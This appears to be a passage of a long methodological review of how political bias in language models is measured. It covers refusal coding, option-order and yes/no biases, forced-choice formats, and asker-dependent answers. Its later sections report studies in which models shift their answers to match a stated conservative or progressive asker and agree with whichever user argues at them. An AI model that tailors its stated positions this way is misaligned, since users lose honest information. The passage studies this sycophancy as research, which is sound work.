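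A researcher who doesn't want to guess how to code refusals can calculate the two extremes. Coding every refusal as left-wing gives a mean of −0.80, and coding every refusal as right-wing gives +0.40, so the mean could be anywhere between them. In general, if a model answers a share r of the questions and those answers average m, the range is r × m ± (1 − r). When a model answers fewer than half the questions, this range always includes zero, however one-sided its answers are, so a researcher can't tell which way the model leans without assuming something about its refusals.

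### Coding rules in real studies

The website Tokenfeed describes a community researcher's benchmark of 98 political questions in 14 policy areas. The benchmark scores every refusal as the most conservative answer. In one run, the models had to choose a side. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 98 questions and was placed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the chart, while GPT-5.3 refused 23 and was placed in the right-authoritarian quadrant. The second run added the option "I prefer not to answer". GPT-5.3 chose it for all 98 questions and scored as the most right-authoritarian of the models tested.

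That result comes entirely from the coding rule. If the researcher had dropped the opt-outs, GPT-5.3 would have had no score, and if the researcher had counted them as midpoints, it would have been in the exact centre of the chart. Its position in the first run isn't independent support, because the same rule turned 23 refusals in that run into conservative answers.

Claude took the opt-out 32 times and moved from left-libertarian to right-authoritarian. The rule that scores each opt-out as −1 could have caused that move by itself. In the first run, Claude scored +0.121 on economics and +0.245 on social questions, where positive numbers are left-libertarian. If the scale runs from −1 to +1, the opt-outs were spread evenly across both sets of questions, and the other 66 answers had the same averages as before, the rule would change the scores to about −0.25 and −0.16 without any new conservative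 answers.

Tokenfeed defends the rule by arguing that a model which declines to endorse universal healthcare is making a political choice in practice. Even if that is right for healthcare, it is hard to see why declining should always count as conservative, since a model that declines to endorse a ban on abortion has withheld support from a conservative policy. Tokenfeed itself calls the scoring aggressive. The benchmark's counts are more useful than its chart because they show that two models used the same opt-out very differently. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hardly changed between the runs, although it didn't answer questions about Taiwan.

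Missing answers also affect quizzes meant for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two quizzes designed to place a person on a partisan scale. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Any score they received would depend heavily on how the quiz treats skipped questions, and its designers presumably had in mind people who skip only occasionally.

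In a larger study, *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a model's partisan direction from other features of its answers. They put American survey questions to 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. They measured partisan direction on divisive topics such as the presidential race, immigration and abortion. On less divisive topics, including climate change, discrimination and foreign policy, they measured what they call engagement, which is mainly how much concern or support for action the model expressed. A model can be close to the centre in partisan direction and still express strong concern on the less divisive topics, as some of the models they classed as centre-right did about discrimination.

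Peng and colleagues report how often the models answered as a separate measure from "engagement" in this sense. On average, the models gave usable answers only 66 percent of the time, even with a second prompt meant to reduce refusals. Openly released models answered 76 percent of the time and closed commercial models only 45 percent. Newer models answered more often than older ones. Comparing the political direction of open and closed models therefore also means comparing models that answered most of the questions with models that answered fewer than half.

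The scoring treats neutral and missing answers in opposite ways. Peng and colleagues asked each question ten times. They subtracted the number of pro-Republican answers from the number of pro-Democratic ones and divided by the total number of answers, including neutral ones. They then reduced the result according to how much the answers varied, so that inconsistent models would score near zero.

Suppose a model gives two pro-Democratic answers to an immigration question and eight neutral ones. Its direction is 2/10, or 0.20, which the reduction for variation lowers to about 0.11. Another model gives two pro-Democratic answers and fails to answer eight times. If the missing answers drop out of the total, as missing data normally do, the second model scores 1.00. It therefore looks completely partisan while the first looks almost neutral, even though both avoided taking a side eight times out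 of ten.

The 41 models with enough answers to score ranged from −0.39 to 1.00 and averaged 0.23, with positive scores leaning Democratic. Peng and colleagues classed 12 as centre-right, 19 as centre-left and 10 as left-leaning. Their finding of a mild leftward tilt fits other surveys, but individual scores need careful interpretation. Claude 3 Sonnet's 1.00 means that all its counted answers favoured Democrats, regardless of how many there were. The researchers also acknowledge that a score near zero can come from either neutral or inconsistent answers.

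The rule for coding non-answers sometimes matters much less. In October 2026 the research team Convovo asked two recent models which candidate to vote for in 479 American elections, three times per election, and told them not to evade the question. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties, or 97 percent. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 952 of its 1,038 such answers, or 92 percent.

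These percentages leave out 313 refusals by GPT and 375 by Grok. As shares of all 1,437 answers from each model, they fall to 75 and 66 percent. With this way of asking, GPT would still have favoured Democrats and Grok would still have favoured Republicans even if every refusal were counted as a vote for the other party. People using the chat apps may not see these recommendations, because according to Convovo both apps refused the same question.

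The refusal rate can change with the test setup. In a follow-up, Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, while GPT did so in only 43. A percentage based on Grok's remaining answers would have covered a small and probably unusual set of elections.

### Groups whose answers are evenly spread

Alignment scores can also mislead when the model answers every question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) argues that the scores often describe the human groups better than they describe the models.

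They gave 43 models, from small base models up to GPT-4, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions ask about facts such as sex, health insurance and income. These facts don't apply to a model, but the questions are useful for checking whether its answers depend on what is asked. People's answers to "What is this person's sex?" divide almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model that reflected the population should show the same contrast.

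Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how evenly each model's answers were spread using entropy, which is lowest when all the probability is on one option and highest when every option is equally likely. For any one base model, the entropy barely changed from question to question. Much of what looked like opinion came from the models' tendency to choose whichever option was labeled A. A model with this tendency would appear liberal on a political survey that lists the liberal answer first.

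To remove this effect, the researchers put the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders for long questions, and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then spread almost perfectly evenly across the options. Tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still generally more evenly spread than the census answers. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but it was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

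A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. In the table above, the moderate group scored 0.90 with such a model and the partisan groups scored 0.69. A partisan group can also score high if its members are divided. A left-leaning group that answered 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent would score 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the more united left group in the table. The model would appear to represent the divided group much better, but only because that group's members agree with one another less.

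Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in OpinionQA's own Pew polls. The base models had been closest to people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on low incomes, and these groups also had the most evenly spread answers within their categories. Widowed people and people over 65, whom OpinionQA had identified as poorly represented, had the least evenly spread answers within their categories. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that the base models imitated similar pools of internet writers, and that few of the workers who rated answers for OpenAI were older people. The spread of answers explains the same ranking without relying on who wrote the training text or rated the answers.

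The critique is strongest for base models. It is weaker where it suggests that the shift towards liberal, educated people in OpenAI's tuned models could be an artefact of option order. In its original answers, text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option rather than spreading it evenly. Santurkar and colleagues had also shuffled the options as a check and found only small changes in the scores. In the newer study's tests on the Pew polls, three large tuned models, including both versions of Llama 3 Instruct, were exceptions to the pattern before the researchers adjusted for option order. Current models may be exceptions more often. GPT-6.1 Sol's picks in the Convovo test were far from evenly split.

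The problem remains for a neutral model, because midpoints and evenly spread answers both produce high scores with moderate or divided groups. A finding that a model "represents moderates" may therefore mean only that it gave noncommittal answers. A study can guard against this by including two simple baselines, one that always picks the midpoint and one that answers at random. If the tested model's scores rank groups in much the same order as either baseline's, the ranking is weak evidence of the model's opinions.

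### Option probabilities and written replies

Studies that read option probabilities rarely have missing answers, because even a model that is about to refuse gives every option some probability. *Polar* (2026), a benchmark of 4,026 multiple-choice items on American and South Korean politics, compares the likelihoods of the options partly to make its scores less sensitive to refusals. All the models it tested fell on the left-progressive side on the American items, but they were nearer the centre and more mixed on the South Korean ones.

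The method can, however, attribute a confident opinion to a model that would almost never state one. Suppose a tuned model starts its reply with "I" 92 percent of the time, as in "I don't take positions on this", with "A" 6 percent of the time and with "B" 2 percent. About 92 of every 100 written replies would be refusals, but the method uses only the percentages for A and B. Dividing each by their total of 8 percent gives a 75 to 25 preference for A.

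OpinionQA's refusal rate doesn't include this kind of refusal. It measures how much probability the model gives the printed option "Refused" and excludes any text that isn't one of the answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability fell on the listed answers and considered the amount reasonable. It was 30 percent or more on average, and notably high for the tuned models. An average of 30 percent would still leave out 70 percent of a model's probability.

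Another difficulty is that OpenAI's interface gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues probabilities for only the five most likely next pieces of text. When an option letter wasn't among the five, the researchers assigned it either the lowest probability shown or the total probability left over, whichever was smaller. This matters little for a model that nearly always answers with a letter, but when a model tends to start with "I" or "As an AI", several option probabilities could be estimates of this kind.

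A model's first-token probabilities can disagree with its written answer even when it does not refuse outright. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues that found this mismatch in tuned models. A score based on probabilities may therefore fail to predict what a user would read.

Reading the written replies and counting the refusals is the better way to learn what users see. The suppressed probabilities help a researcher find a lean behind an output policy. In the example of the voting-age raters, they would reveal the two-to-one ratio that remained after training. A preference for the letter A could produce the same imbalance, though. Before calling such a ratio a lean, a researcher would want to check that it holds when the options are reordered and the wording is reversed, and that it matches what the model writes when it does answer.

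### What a study should report

Studies should report the answer rate first, by model and topic, because an overall rate of 80 percent could hide a model's refusal to answer any question about abortion. They should count midpoint answers, opt-outs listed in the question and written refusals separately. Studies that use answer probabilities should report how much of the total probability fell on the listed options. Every study should also describe the prompt and any information the model had about the asker, because survey answers vary with who is asking.

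Next come the coding rule and the scores under the other rules. For the invented model and for the two in Convovo's test, the results look like this, with Democratic or left-wing answers scored as −1 and Republican or right-wing ones as +1:

| Model | Answer rate | Refusals dropped | Refusals at midpoint | Refusals all left | Refusals all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.80 | +0.40 |
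| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78% | −0.95 | −0.73 | −0.95 | −0.51 |
| Grok 4.7 | 74% | +0.83 | +0.60 | +0.34 | +0.86 |

The few choices of independent and other candidates count as 0, except in the column that drops refusals, which covers only the two main parties. The last two columns show whether the sign of the score depends on the coding rule. They are limits, since a model's refusals are unlikely to fall entirely on one side. The scores for GPT and Grok have the same sign in every column. The data for the invented model support "left-wing" and "right-wing" equally well, so the study should report the direction as unknown and ask the 60 refused questions in another way.

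## Experiments that change the answer format

Researchers can change the answer format by forbidding refusals, adding an opt-out, replacing a rating scale with yes or no, or asking for an essay. The same model often gives a different answer after such a change. A forced choice may reveal a lean that the model's usual reply leaves out, but it may also create one by ruling out the reply the model would otherwise give.

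### Forced and unforced answers to a political quiz

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that had given the quiz to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

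Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the quiz without any such instruction. Four of the ten never gave a valid answer, and GPT-3.5's newer version gave one across the 62 propositions. Even the model with the most valid answers, a version of Mistral 7B, gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 percent, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, but 63 percent went on to argue both sides and 22 percent argued for one side only, which the quiz had no way to record. Just 6 percent were refusals.

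The researchers next increased the pressure in steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-3.5 models then gave valid answers at least 80 percent of the time, while the GPT-4 models hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when threats were added. Comparisons of these models on the compass therefore mix models that answered under pressure with models that mostly didn't.

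Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers are left-wing and libertarian. Over ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Neither model's score ever left the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, though, so the direction of its lean varied much less than the size.

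Finally, the same two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts, with an instruction to take a clear stance. Compared with their multiple-choice answers, GPT-3.5 changed sides on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. Röttger and colleagues report that most of the changes were to the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian end on social ones. But all 42 changes were from agreeing to disagreeing. A real political shift should also have produced some changes from disagreeing to agreeing, since the quiz includes statements that appeal to each side. The models may have agreed too readily when choosing from a list, or disagreed too readily when writing these pieces.

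### Removing the middle and adding "don't know"

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made smaller changes to Pew survey questions and collected 50 answers to each version from nine models. One experiment compared questions with and without a middle option. When the middle option is removed, people tend to move to the mild answers on either side. The three Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same, and their share of mild answers rose by 20 to 26 percentage points. The largest increase among the Llama 2 base models was 12 points, so the tuned models had apparently relied more on the middle option. The measure combines the mild answers on both sides, so it doesn't show which side gained more.

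In another experiment, the researchers kept the midpoint and added a "don't know" option. Given this choice, some people without an opinion pick "don't know" instead of the midpoint. The midpoint's share of answers fell by 2 to 4 points in the Llama 2 base models, hardly changed in the chat versions, and rose by 12 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If tuned models chose the midpoint because they had no opinion, as most of Sturgis and colleagues' interviewees did, adding "don't know" should have reduced its share. A trained preference for the midpoint fits the result somewhat better.

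Scrambling the letters inside words, a change that ought not to matter, raised the same count of mild answers by almost 16 points in the smallest chat model. That model's 20-point response to removing the middle option may therefore be largely general instability. In the largest chat model, scrambling made no significant difference. Tjuatja and colleagues also repeated each request until the model gave a valid answer, which removed refusals from the data. They wanted to include GPT-4 but found it extremely difficult to get valid answers from it.

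### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referenda

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared a questionnaire with votes on real legislation. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler put its 75 questions to 72 models in German, with arguments for and against each proposal. The analysis covers 66 of the models and 67 of the questions. The models had to answer "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", and Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house.

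All 66 models fell in a narrow region left of the parliamentary centre. Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between a party's place in that order and its agreement with the model. A value of −1 means agreement fell at every step to the right, and +1 means it rose at every step. The correlation averaged −0.77 for the eight flagship models he could also test on referenda.

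Those models also voted on 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main condition they read the short summary from the official voters' booklet, again in German, and had to answer yes or no. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations. The average correlation was now +0.34, but agreement peaked near the middle of the list, so this doesn't put the models on the right. Five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. On average, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points and agreement with the centre-right FDP by only 6. No single model's referendum correlation was statistically significant, but all eight shifted in the same direction.

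Non-answers affected the questionnaire and referendum results differently. On the questionnaire, Barmettler coded each missing answer as 50 out of 100, a midpoint that the models could not choose. This probably had little effect on the overall result, since he had excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, and the models still sat left of centre when he coded missing answers as 0, 25, 75 or 100. The referendum results exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98 percent of the votes in the main condition, so they describe only models that were willing to vote. Gemini refused just 13 percent when it received the full booklet, with both sides' arguments, so a different choice of main condition would have kept it in. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when it had more to read.

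Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills with costs attached. However, Smartvote questions can be specific too, such as whether to introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questionnaire prompts also included counterarguments, but the short referendum summaries did not. The referenda covered different proposals from the questionnaire, so the experiment changed the political content as well as the format.

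The scale changed from four points to two. Barmettler acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of this from a real change in behaviour, but argues that it could not have reversed the pattern. In principle, it could have. For example, suppose a model answers "rather yes" to two questions, a left-wing party answers "rather no" to both, and a right-wing party answers "rather yes" to one and "no" to the other. Barmettler's questionnaire formula penalises the square of the distance between answers, with "yes" at 100, "rather yes" at 75, "rather no" at 25 and "no" at 0. The model therefore has 75 percent agreement with the left-wing party and 72 percent with the right-wing one. If every answer becomes a plain yes or no, those figures become 0 and 50 percent. Reversing the pattern in eight models would take many such cases favouring the same side, which seems unlikely. Recomputing the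 questionnaire scores from yes-or-no versions of the same answers would show whether the change of scale could explain the reversal.

Models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9 percent of the time. Barmettler doubts that memory explains the centrist pattern, because knowing a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that always voted with the winner it remembered would agree with each party as often as that party had won, and centrist parties probably win more often than those at either end. His better evidence is that models did not match results significantly less often for votes held after their release. But the samples are small. Llama 4 Maverick matched 75 percent of earlier results and 62.5 percent of the eight later ones.

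Two models voted no almost regardless of the proposal. Grok rejected 91 percent of the measures that progressives supported and 94 percent of those that conservatives supported. Mistral's figures were 78 and 88 percent. Barmettler calls this aversion to change, but it could be a bias toward the word "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) turned neutral A/B questions into yes/no questions in English, and answers equivalent to "no" rose by between 31 and 203 percent, depending on the model, though those models are now old. Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that "no" is "at once logical verdict, lexical token, and last-printed option", so a single phrasing can't show which of these the model responds to.

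Mistral's answers in other languages are evidence that aversion to change doesn't explain its votes. Of the referenda it answered, it voted yes on 17 percent in German and 82 percent in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. It refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, but its yes rate would still be about 48 percent if every refusal were counted as a no. An aversion to change should produce a low yes rate in Romansh too. It is a better explanation of Grok's votes, since Grok voted yes on no more than 17 percent of the referenda in any of the four languages.

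### Trade-offs without an obvious party side

Most of these questions have a recognisable left-wing answer. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) instead uses issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power or how the law should treat sex work. Each item places two opposing policies at the ends of a five-point scale. A model can't support both, and it can avoid taking a side only by choosing the midpoint, which means indifference. Neither policy naturally comes first, so Nikolaev presented them in both orders.

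Both large and small models seldom declared neutrality, and their answers were often incoherent. When they took stances, they agreed with one another to a degree Nikolaev calls remarkable.

Presenting the policies in both orders matters here because an inconsistent model can look moderate when its answers are averaged. Suppose 1 means "keep nuclear power" and 5 means "close it down", and a model answers 2. With the policies swapped, it answers 2 again, which now supports closure and converts to 4 on the original scale. Its average is 3, the same as for a model that chose the midpoint both times, although the first model took a side each time.

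It is less clear why these models avoided the midpoint when models in other studies have used it freely. One possibility is that developers train models to be careful about topics like abortion or immigration, and that this training does not carry over to issues without a familiar partisan divide. Another is that the midpoint in this test expresses indifference, so a model that would choose "it depends" may not choose it. An experiment could test this by offering both options.

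### Answers in thirty words

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind several chatbots on more than two dozen political questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that 80 percent of the OpenAI model's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while more than 90 percent of Gemini's gave both sides. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in 57 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered its right-leaning ones.

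The prompt limited each answer to 30 words but did not tell the models to choose a side. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The question set came from a Stanford and Dartmouth study that used the same prompt with a longer limit.

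The word limit is a problem because a caveat is the easiest thing to cut from a short answer. The ban on the first person also ruled out "I don't take sides on this", and the word "essay" in the prompt may have implied that the answer should argue for a position.

Still, thirty words are enough to present two sides, as this 27-word example shows: "Supporters say a national popular vote would make every ballot count equally. Opponents say the Electoral College protects smaller states and forces candidates to build broad coalitions." Gemini managed something similar on nearly every question. The limit can't explain why Gemini and the OpenAI model differed so much, since it applied to both. It may act as a mild forced choice about what to leave out. If a model drops the conservative argument first on issue after issue, that is some evidence of a lean, even if its longer answers would include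 both arguments.

Some of the questions make a count of one-sided answers hard to interpret. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini gave both sides, and no other model gave an argument in favour. A balanced answer is not obviously better here, and many conservatives would also give only the case against. To test the objection, a researcher could keep the same questions, vary only the word limit, such as 30, 100 and 300 words, and report the results for each question separately.

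### Does a forced choice reveal a lean or create one?

Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model takes only when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. Nogueira and colleagues object that a questionnaire records a preference even for a model that would always decline to state one to a real user. Tam's point about default picks that happen to fall on the liberal side raises the same doubt.

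Forced answers can still contain information about a model's preferences. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* tested social bias with and without the option "Prefer not to answer". Adding the option rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points, and the answers the model still gave closely matched its forced ones. If forcing had created those preferences, they should have faded once the model could decline. However, the test concerned stereotypes, and developers may have trained models differently on politics.

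The results of *Mind the Gap* are more mixed. It had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice, Llama 3.1 405B's two rankings correlated at only about 0.2. When the model could answer the abstract comparisons neutrally, the first ranking used only the preferences it volunteered, and the correlation with its forced choices in the dilemmas rose to about 0.7. This suggests that forced choices are informative when a model has a preference to volunteer, but quite noisy when it has none. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, which made too few choices to give a reliable ranking.

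Researchers also disagree about how far the format distorts political scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test, arguing that models lean the same way on many questionnaires. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds a single run of the test unreliable, because wording, language and answer format can all change the result. Both can be true, since rewording greatly changed the scores of the two models Röttger and colleagues tested, but not which way they leaned. But if the questionnaires all forbid neutral answers, they may share the same fault, so their agreement is limited support for the test.

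Several checks can help separate a lean from an effect of the format. The simplest is to ask the same question many times, but this only works if the model's answers can vary. Röttger et al. and Barmettler both set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At that setting a model gives its most probable answer every time, so a preference of 51 to 49 looks the same as one of 99 to 1. A few repeats are also not enough, because a model that favours one side 60 percent of the time will give identical answers in about one in eleven sets of five.

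Repeating a question doesn't remove the effect of a model's habits, such as choosing the first option or saying "no", so the researcher must also reverse the order of the options and the wording of the question. Huang does this by flipping every irrelevant factor in balanced pairs. The table applies this to two invented models, which must answer yes or no. It shows the percentage of answers that favour lowering the voting age, which are "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

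| Question | Order of options | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the voting age be lowered to 16? | Yes, no | 88 | 20 |
| Should the voting age be lowered to 16? | No, yes | 80 | 10 |
| Should the voting age stay at 18? | Yes, no | 78 | 80 |
| Should the voting age stay at 18? | No, yes | 86 | 90 |

Model A's answers favour the change in every row, with an average of 83 percent, and vary only slightly with order and wording. Model B averages 50 percent because 80 to 90 percent of its answers are "no", whatever the question. A study that used only the first question would report that B strongly opposes votes at 16, while one that used only the second would report that B strongly supports them.

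Tests also need to vary the position of any opt-out option. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved an "unknown" option between three positions in a test of social bias. The overall abstention rate changed little, from 92.6 percent when the option came first to about 95 percent in the other two positions. But on 7.8 percent of the items, the model switched between answering and abstaining because of position alone. A model's refusal to choose on a single issue may therefore be less reliable than its overall abstention rate suggests.

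Even if Model A passes all these checks, they show only that it chooses consistently between two options. To find out whether the two-option format produced that choice, a researcher has to compare it with formats that let the model stay neutral. Suppose Model A declines 90 percent of the time when it can. If its remaining answers favour a lower voting age by about four to one, as its forced answers did, the format probably didn't create the preference. If they split evenly, the format may have created it. Fifty repeats would yield only about five answers that take a side, and a model with no preference would split them four to one or wider more than a third of the time. The comparison would therefore need several hundred repeats.

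Researchers can also compare multiple-choice answers with free text, but they have to read the replies where the formats disagree. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asked models for their stance on political posts in three formats: a multiple-choice answer, a reply and a comment. Two annotators checked 30 cases in which the formats disagreed, for a total of 90 individual results. They found three errors by the model that had labelled the answers, and 22 results where the answer agreed or disagreed only weakly or indirectly. Answers could also differ because one addressed a politician's action and another the person or group involved. "Support" in one format and "weak support" in another may express the same position, so counting them as a contradiction can exaggerate how unstable the model is.

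*VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model keeps the same values when a prompt frames a controversy from opposite sides, and finds a trade-off between refusing and expressing values. A model that refuses both prompts is perfectly consistent but shows no position, so consistency across formats is evidence of a lean only when the model takes a side in each of them.

A model may also show the same preference in every check that uses a forced format, but never show it in other formats. It would then be wrong to say that the model pushes that view on people who ask for information. But the results from forced formats would still predict what the model does when someone orders it to pick a candidate, or when a task leaves it no neutral option.

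## Experiments that change who asks and how hard they press

A model can infer who is asking a survey question even when the prompt doesn't say. If it infers that survey writers are liberal and shifts its answers to suit them, its sycophancy will look like a liberal lean. Averaging its answers to askers from opposite sides can also make sycophancy look like neutrality. To test for either effect, researchers have to change the asker and keep the question the same.

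### The same questions from different askers

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models three sets of political questions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans. For the survey questions, they used OpinionQA's distance measure to see which party each model was closer to. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

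All six models leaned left on all three sets when the prompt didn't describe the asker. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most and put one sentence in front of each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
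| No description | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Each range covers the six models. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved right of centre when the asker was presented as conservative, and GPT-4o moved about halfway there. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed no model's share by more than about five points, so the political content of the introduction mattered.

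GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed most, to 14 or 15 percent. If askers were split evenly between progressives and conservatives, these two models would be closer to Democrats on 49.5 to 54 percent of questions overall. They would look almost perfectly balanced, even though each group would mostly get answers that favored its own side.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have hedged in an ordinary reply. A model might also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly explains some of the shift. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models' answers also moved right, though less far, when the asker claimed only to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, studying policy attitudes.

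### Why the conservative asker had more effect

The models moved about eight times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to a ceiling effect. The models were already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of questions, so that share could rise by at most 30 points but fall by more than 70. Using the midpoint of each range, the models covered about three-fifths of the available room for each asker.

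The distance measure is limited because a model that already picks the single option nearest to the Democrats' spread of answers can get no closer to them. The ratio of eight is also unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive asker's mean effect on the distance from Democrats was 0.000, but the conservative asker still had the larger effect on every model.

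Törnberg and Schimmel offer as further evidence for the ceiling that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a fixed left-wing disposition would produce the opposite pattern, since the most left-wing models should resist a conservative most. But the correlation shows little about where the default lean comes from. With only six models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. And if the conservative sentence brings every model to roughly the same place, those that start further left will move further, whatever caused their starting position.

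The pattern may also depend on the questions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models questions from British, American and Australian election studies, then reworded them with one side's vocabulary or assumptions. On a five-point scale, left-wing wording moved the answers left by 0.74 points on average, while right-wing wording moved them right by only 0.23. These models therefore had plenty of room to move left, the direction that models also favoured when the user was liberal.

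### What models expect the asker to want

Törnberg and Schimmel directly tested what models assume about the asker, using the 30 most partisan survey questions. Before answering, each model had to name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear." With no description of the asker, models named the option most associated with Democrats 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a progressive asker and 19 percent for a conservative one.

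The researchers treat these reports as behaviour, not as insight into how the models work, because a model's account of its reasons can differ from the computation that produced its answer. If the training text links questions like these with Democratic answers, that link could produce both the model's guess about the asker and its answer, without either causing the other.

Two of their other results suggest that the default left lean is not just a result of tailoring answers to a liberal researcher. When models described the likely asker, 94 percent of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but the average rating of this person's politics was 3.9, almost exactly the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers also tried introductions from a retiree with a mailed survey and from an "ordinary American". Each increased the distance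 from Democrats by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the lean came only from tailoring answers to academics, the retiree's introduction should have shifted the answers more.

The models may answer as if anyone who doesn't claim to be conservative wants a liberal answer. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, whose replies to a politically neutral user overlapped most with its replies to a Democrat. Whether or not this explains the lean, a user who gives no political cue gets a left-leaning answer by default, though one sentence from the user can reverse it.

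### Five turns of questions or arguments

Survey experiments like these record one answer to one prompt. Nogueira and colleagues instead had each of 13 assistants hold 228 five-turn conversations about 38 claims, such as "Abortion should be decriminalized in Brazil". Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played users who were undecided, supported the claim or opposed it.

In the direct version, the user asks for the assistant's opinion, rephrases the question, tells it to pick a side, and then becomes confrontational. In the indirect version, the user never asks for an opinion. A supporter or opponent argues for their side with growing force, while the undecided user explores both sides and presses the assistant to weigh them. A judge, the model Qwen3.5-397B, reads the conversation and classifies the last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, neutral or refusing. The three verdicts on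 a topic then combine into one of nine labels:

| Label | Verdicts for the undecided user, the supporter and the opponent |
|---|---|
| Agree | Agree with the claim for all three |
| Leaning agree | Agree for two, neutral or refusal for the third |
| Disagree | Disagree for all three |
| Leaning disagree | Disagree for two, neutral or refusal for the third |
| Neutral | Neutral for all three |
| Refusal | Refusal for all three |
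| Sycophant | Agree for the supporter, disagree for the opponent |
| Contrarian | Disagree for the supporter, agree for the opponent |
| Inconsistent | Any other combination |

The median assistant was sycophantic on 50 percent of topics when users asked direct questions and on 79 percent when they argued. That is about 1.6 times as many, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as two to three times. Only Llama 4 Maverick ever refused all three users, on three of the 38 topics and only under direct questions.

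Three assistants mostly held their positions, and four did not. The table compares the two groups. A model counts as holding a position when its label is one of the first four above.

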